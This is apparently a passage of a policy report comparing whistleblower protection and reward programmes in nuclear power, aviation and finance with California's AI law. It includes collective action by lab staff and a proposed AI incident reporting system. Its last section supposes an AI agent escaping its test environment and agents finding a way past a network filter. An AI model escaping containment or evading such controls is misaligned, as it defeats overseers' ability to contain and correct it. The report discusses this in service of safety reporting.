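Employees can also raise a concern as a group. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of them worked at OpenAI. A petition can rely entirely on public facts, and a company can't easily single out one signatory among hundreds.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that staff should organise. Two or more employees can form an informal group without a recognised union, and federal labour law forbids the company from firing them for belonging to it or for planning demands about working conditions. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports people interested in doing this. The article points out that many safety demands are also workplace demands, such as better whistleblower protection, more safety staff, or limits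 on AI that could automate researchers' own jobs.

Labour law protects some joint demands better than others. OpenAI employees who jointly ask for clear rules on talking to auditors are plainly raising a working condition, because those rules affect how they can be disciplined. A joint demand to abandon a model design has a much weaker link to working conditions, since it concerns the company's product. Labour law also excludes supervisors and managers, and it doesn't permit anyone to publish trade secrets.

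In the article's hypothetical case, staff refuse to work on a design that is harder to monitor. If they stay at work and refuse only that task, the labour board would generally treat this as a partial strike, which the law does not protect. A full strike over working conditions has more protection, though the company may hire permanent replacements. Section 1102.5 separately protects employees who refuse to do something illegal, which would include taking part in a breach of SB 53.

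Groups of employees at several companies might agree to slow their work. Antitrust law largely exempts workers who cooperate over pay and conditions, but it is unclear whether that exemption would cover an agreement among staff at rival laboratories to stop a line of research.

Supporters of collective action rely more on bargaining power than on law. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear losing staff who decide they work for the bad guys. Astral Codex Ten adds that good AI researchers are nearly irreplaceable, so a laboratory would hesitate to fire dozens at once. OpenAI dismissed three well-known safety researchers on suspicion of mishandling information, which suggests that a small group can't count on the same hesitation.

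## What do nuclear power, aviation and finance do differently?

An engineer at an American nuclear plant can discuss a safety concern with outside experts without asking her employer, because those experts work for the regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants, writes their safety rules and keeps its own inspectors at every operating site. Whistleblower systems in aviation and finance also depend on specialist regulators.

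### Nuclear power

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act covers employees of companies that hold or seek an NRC licence, and of their contractors. It protects employees who tell their employer about a suspected violation of nuclear safety law, refuse to take part in one, testify before Congress or help the government enforce the law. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. The two-step standard of proof is the same as in SB 53. If the department takes more than a year to reach a final decision, the employee can sue in federal court.

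The Labor Department handles the employee's compensation. The NRC enforces its own rules against retaliation, and can fine an operator, suspend its licence or ban a manager from nuclear work for deliberately breaking them. Section 211 also bars the NRC from delaying action on a serious hazard because a retaliation complaint is pending.

Since 1996 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has expected operators to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which staff feel free to raise concerns with managers or the NRC. The policy statement that sets out this expectation is not binding like a regulation. But when inspectors find that staff have become afraid to speak, the NRC can write to the operator and ask for a plan to fix the problem, as it did in 2016 at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. No American agency inspects AI laboratories to check whether staff feel free to raise concerns.

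Section 211 protects employees more in practice than California's section 1102.5, although its wording is hardly more generous. Both statutes focus on violations of law, but nuclear rules cover almost everything that could go wrong. For example, operators must promptly find and correct defects in safety equipment, so an engineer whose managers ignore a faulty pump can nearly always name a violation. An AI engineer who finds that a model can plan cyberattacks often can't name one.

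The NRC has used its powers forcefully, though sometimes late. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, discovered that the plant was moving hot spent fuel into a cooling pool sooner than its rules allowed. *Time* magazine reported in 1996 that he had pressed his managers for about 18 months before going to the NRC, and that the NRC had known about the practice for years. After the story appeared, the NRC kept the plant's three reactors shut, one of which never reopened, and ordered the operator to hire independent monitors to oversee its handling of employees' concerns. In 1997 the NRC fined the company $2.1 million for a range of violations.

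Compensation can also be slow. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer on a nuclear waste project at Hanford in Washington State, lost his position in 2010 after questioning the safety of its design. His employer, URS, denied retaliating and settled his case for $4.1 million five years later.

### Aviation

Congress passed the main whistleblower law for airline staff, known as AIR21, in 2000. It protects employees who tell their employer or the federal government about a suspected violation of air safety rules. Employees who face retaliation have 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, which applies the two-step standard of proof. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can investigate the safety problem, fine the airline and ground its aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress amended the law in 2020 to explicitly cover aircraft manufacturers' staff.

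AIR21 gives employees no way to move a slow case to federal court. John Barnett, a former Boeing quality manager, complained in January 2017 that the company had punished him for reporting defects, which Boeing denied. He died in March 2024, partway through giving evidence in the case, which had still not reached a hearing. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act borrows much of AIR21's procedure but would let an employee sue in federal court after 180 days.

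The FAA has also been too close to an airline it regulated. Two of its inspectors reported that a supervisor had let Southwest Airlines keep flying dozens of aircraft that had missed required checks for cracks. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million the following year.

A pilot who has made a dangerous mistake may fear punishment by the FAA more than by her employer. In December 1974 a TWA jet flew into a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up a reporting system in 1975, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also punish them. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

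NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, mechanic or controller sends NASA a confidential description of what went wrong.
2. NASA's analysts may call her for details. They then return the part of the form that identifies her and remove names from the report.
3. NASA warns the people who can fix the hazard, and adds the anonymous report to a public database.

The FAA may not use reports made to NASA to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved incompetence, an accident or a crime, and she must have had no FAA violation in the previous five years. This policy binds only the FAA, so an airline could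 still discipline her.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Many describe hazards that nobody intended, for which there may be no violation to punish.

### Finance

The SEC pays whistleblowers for useful information. If the sanctions in a case, including fines and repaid profits, exceed $1 million, awards must total 10 to 30% of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Whistleblowers can report confidentially, or anonymously if a lawyer represents them.

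Suppose an engineer reports that her laboratory lied to investors about a safety test, and the SEC collects $10 million. When the largest possible award is $5 million or less, the SEC presumes that a whistleblower should get the maximum of 30% of the money collected, provided she did not take part in the wrongdoing, delay unreasonably or interfere with internal reporting. The engineer would probably receive $3 million. If the SEC won the case but could not collect the money, she would receive nothing, as happened to one whistleblower in 2025.

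National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) gives the tips and total awards for the last four financial years, which end on 30 September. The numbers of people paid come from SEC reports and news coverage.

| Financial year | Tips | People paid | Total awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 68 | about $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 24,000 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
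| 2025 | 27,000 | 48 | about $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 65 | about $158 million | $2.4 million |

A few very large awards distort the averages. In 2023, one person received $279 million, nearly half the total awarded that year. Two people also inflated the tip counts by sending about 12,000 of the tips in 2025 and over 14,000 in 2024.

In 2025 the SEC paid awards to 48 claimants, about one in seven, and turned down 275. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, written for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, Smoak (2026) still considers the SEC stingy despite the recovery in awards.

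Future awards may shrink because the SEC is collecting less. According to the SEC (2026), it obtained orders for $1.095 billion in the 2026 financial year, but a separate case had already satisfied $235 million of that. The remaining $860 million compares with about $2.7 billion on a similar basis the year before. Awards from those orders would total at most $258 million, even if whistleblowers had prompted every case and the SEC collected every dollar. According to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026), less than 7% of the SEC's new standalone cases concerned listed companies and their subsidiaries, the lowest share since at least 2013. A report from an engineer at a listed laboratory may therefore be less likely to lead to a case.

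Paying for tips also doesn't guarantee that the SEC will recognise a good one. Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst, began warning the SEC about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud in 2000, but the agency did not uncover the fraud before it collapsed in 2008. Congress created the reward programme in 2010. Outsiders have difficulty judging the programme, partly because the SEC publishes less about it than it once did. In *Going Dark(er)*, Platt (2023) called the programme's 2022 report the least transparent in the agency's history.

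### Do rewards weaken internal reporting?

Companies worry that staff who could earn millions from the SEC will stop reporting problems internally. The evidence most often cited against this comes from the SEC's 2021 awards. According to the National Law Review, about 60% of that year's recipients were current or former insiders, and more than 75% of those insiders had raised their concerns internally or understood that their supervisors or compliance staff already knew. People often quote this as "75% of successful whistleblowers", but that percentage excludes outsiders, and the share of all recipients is about 45%.

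In earlier years, over 80% of the insiders who won awards had raised their concerns internally before going to the SEC, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The fall since then is consistent with the companies' fear, but it is weak evidence, because the SEC paid more people in 2021 than in all previous years combined and the mix of cases may have changed. The SEC has since stopped publishing the figure, according to an article on JD Supra.

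Even a stable figure could not settle the question, because it includes only people who won awards and omits employees whose companies fixed the problem after an internal report. It also can't show how many insiders would have reported internally if the SEC had offered no money. NAVEX's *Two individuals distorted the SEC Office of the Whistleblower report* gives a reassuring view of companies' internal systems, but NAVEX sells such systems, including the one Anthropic uses.

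The SEC tries to limit the problem by rewarding internal reporting. It can raise an award if the whistleblower used her company's reporting channel. If she then contacts the SEC within 120 days, it treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day she told the company, so she stays ahead of a colleague who went straight to the SEC in the meantime.

The Justice Department gives companies a similar incentive. Under the reward programme it began testing in 2024, a company that reports a crime within 120 days of an internal complaint can qualify for a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it, even if the whistleblower reported it to them first. The company must also meet the department's other conditions, such as voluntary disclosure, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026).

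These rules reduce the disadvantage of reporting internally for someone seeking an award, but Dodd-Frank still doesn't protect someone who tells only her manager. A reward programme for AI would be better if it also protected internal reports. Kohn and Luskin (2025) consider that protection one of the most important features of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

### How AI law compares

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Finance | AI in California |
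|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Staff of operators and contractors | Staff of airlines, manufacturers and contractors | Staff who report to the SEC. At listed companies, also staff who report internally | Any employee who reports a violation. Only covered employees who report a lawful catastrophic danger |
| What may they report? | Suspected violations of nuclear safety law | Suspected violations of air safety rules | Suspected securities violations | Violations of law, and catastrophic dangers |
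| Who may receive the report? | Employer, federal authorities, Congress | Employer, federal government | SEC. At listed companies, also managers, other federal agencies and Congress | Certain managers and colleagues, and public authorities |
| What must they prove? | The report contributed to the punishment | The same | The same under Sarbanes-Oxley. Often more under Dodd-Frank | The report contributed to the punishment |
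| Is there a reward? | No | No | 10 to 30% of the money collected | No |
| Can an expert regulator act? | Yes, the NRC | Yes, the FAA | Yes, the SEC | No specialist regulator. The Attorney General can sue |

California's standard of proof is as good as those in nuclear power and aviation, and SB 53 covers reports of some dangers even when no rule has been broken. The biggest difference, shown in the last row, is that California has no technical agency that writes AI safety rules and inspects laboratories. This matters because a whistleblower can win a retaliation case without anyone fixing the danger she reported. The EU's AI Office is closer to such an agency. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models and fine them.

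Even when a whistleblower does everything right, the result depends partly on the regulator's powers. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes an insider whose reports to US regulators contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles. Those regulators already had the power to deal with unsafe cars, but no US agency is known to have a comparable power to recall a dangerous AI model.

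### What 30 famous cases can show

Some researchers want a government office dedicated to AI whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines earlier whistleblowers in other industries to find out what such an office would need. Beri and Baker know of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which is more theoretical.

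The researchers picked 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, recording 58 pieces of information from interviews, news reports and academic work. They gave a range where the evidence was incomplete.

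| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | at least 90% |
| Appeared to have a moral motive, alone or with others | at least 87% |
| Reported first to someone outside | 50% |
| Made their last report to someone outside | at least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Had a financial motive, alone or with others | 27% |
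| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats, including Arnold Gundersen, who worked in the nuclear industry, and John Michael Gavitt, who worked at GE Aircraft Engines. The 30 also include Barnett and Tamosaitis.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small and includes only famous cases and people who reported successfully. The selection of famous cases probably explains why so few sought anonymity, because anonymous sources rarely end up on lists of well-known whistleblowers. It may also inflate the retaliation figure, since a dismissal is more newsworthy than a quiet correction. Even if the sample were random, retaliation against 17 of 30 people would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

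The study can't show what makes people speak up, because it has no comparison group of people who found similar wrongdoing but stayed silent. Beri and Baker looked for information about silent colleagues, but the records were too sparse to publish. They found that at least 43% of the whistleblowers had to overcome a fear of retaliation and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act. Those who stayed silent may have been more afraid or known less.

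The 30 cases also provide little evidence about rewards. Only four of these whistleblowers used a formal process that could have paid them, so Beri and Baker base their case for rewards mainly on other research. They cite Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report. Wallmeier found conflicting evidence on whether money can "crowd out" moral motives, making people who would have spoken up anyway less willing to do so. Beri and Baker still think the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks.

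### What an AI whistleblower office would do

Beri and Baker propose an office that would accept anonymous tips, pay rewards and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. They also want a ban on retaliation, witness protection for people threatened with violence, and possibly visas for foreign whistleblowers. The advice service would especially help AI staff, who often can't tell whether a danger breaks a rule. It would resemble AIWI's Third Opinion service, but unlike Third Opinion, a government office could be an eligible recipient of their reports under most whistleblower laws.

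The office would need enough staff to find the good tips. Beri and Baker note that critics consider the SEC's programme badly understaffed, with 30 to 50 employees for tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips, because fewer people work at the laboratories, but it would need researchers who could evaluate a training run. Laboratories pay these researchers much more than governments usually do.

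Rewards could also attract false reports. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to penalties, because companies that expect fines even when they comply have less reason to comply. Their argument addresses fears about wrongful penalties well, but a small office could still spend months investigating false claims about complicated models.

LawAI expects AI whistleblowers to remain a key source of information no matter how well the government monitors laboratories. It points out that even in the closely regulated securities industry, the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. But the SEC's success with whistleblowers depends on its ability to collect large sums from companies that break securities law.

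### Rewards need penalties

Penalties for AI companies in California are too small to support generous rewards. The table applies the SEC's percentages to existing maximum penalties, although none of these laws provides for rewards. The EU example assumes a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion.

| Maximum penalty | 10% reward | 30% reward |
|---|---|---|
| California fine for one act of retaliation: $10,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
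| SB 53 penalty for one violation: $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| EU AI Act fine of 3% of turnover: $600 million | $60 million | $180 million |

An engineer earning Anthropic's median pay would lose $835,500 in 18 months without work. A whistleblower award of 30% of penalties would cover that loss only if the state collected the maximum penalty for three violations. A single maximum penalty would not qualify for an award under the SEC's rules, which require sanctions of more than $1 million.

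Beri and Baker recognise that rewards depend on penalties. They want penalties large enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law, and suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 30% if penalties stay low. They also warn that very generous rewards could make companies resist other rules, such as mandatory audits, so lawmakers might do better to expand the programme gradually.

A reward programme would work better for export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, because the government can already impose large fines for breaking them. In 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei. At the SEC's rates, a whistleblower in such a case would receive $30 million to $90 million. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2025 to create an export control reward programme modelled on the SEC's, according to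 Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*.

Whistleblowers could also help enforce international agreements on AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list whistleblower programmes among six ways for countries to check each other's compliance. Unlike some of the technical methods, these programmes need no new hardware. However, the researchers consider their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. For example, a secret project with 20 carefully chosen staff might never produce a whistleblower, however large the reward.

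None of these programmes would pay an engineer who reported a danger that involved no legal violation, because there would be no penalty to share. A programme limited to violations could encourage staff to spend time documenting a missing transparency report while a more dangerous but lawful plan went ahead. Lawmakers could offer a fixed payment from public funds for warnings about lawful dangers, but someone would have to decide which warnings were valuable, including those about disasters that never happened.

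### An incident reporting system for AI

NASA's system could be a better model for handling dangers that may not involve breaking any rule. If an AI agent escaped its test environment and an engineer stopped it before it did any harm, she could describe the incident to a neutral body, which would remove identifying details and warn other laboratories. Such incidents may be common if the allegations in California's lawsuit against OpenAI are accurate.

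Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments collect reports of harmful AI incidents, and treat this as a separate tool from whistleblower protection. An engineer who thinks her managers would welcome a warning may need only a convenient way to share it, while one who expects them to punish her needs a law against retaliation.

The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it controls their licences. AI engineers don't need a licence and have little to fear from a regulator, so a reporting system for AI would have to protect them from their employers instead. A law could treat reports to a neutral body as protected disclosures and let engineers share trade secrets with it in confidence.

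Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI laboratories than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands of flights a day, but only a few companies train the most capable models. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could identify the laboratory, and perhaps the engineer. The neutral body could instead publish only the general weakness, for example that agents had found a way past a common type of network filter. That would protect the engineer better but give other laboratories less information for fixing the problem.
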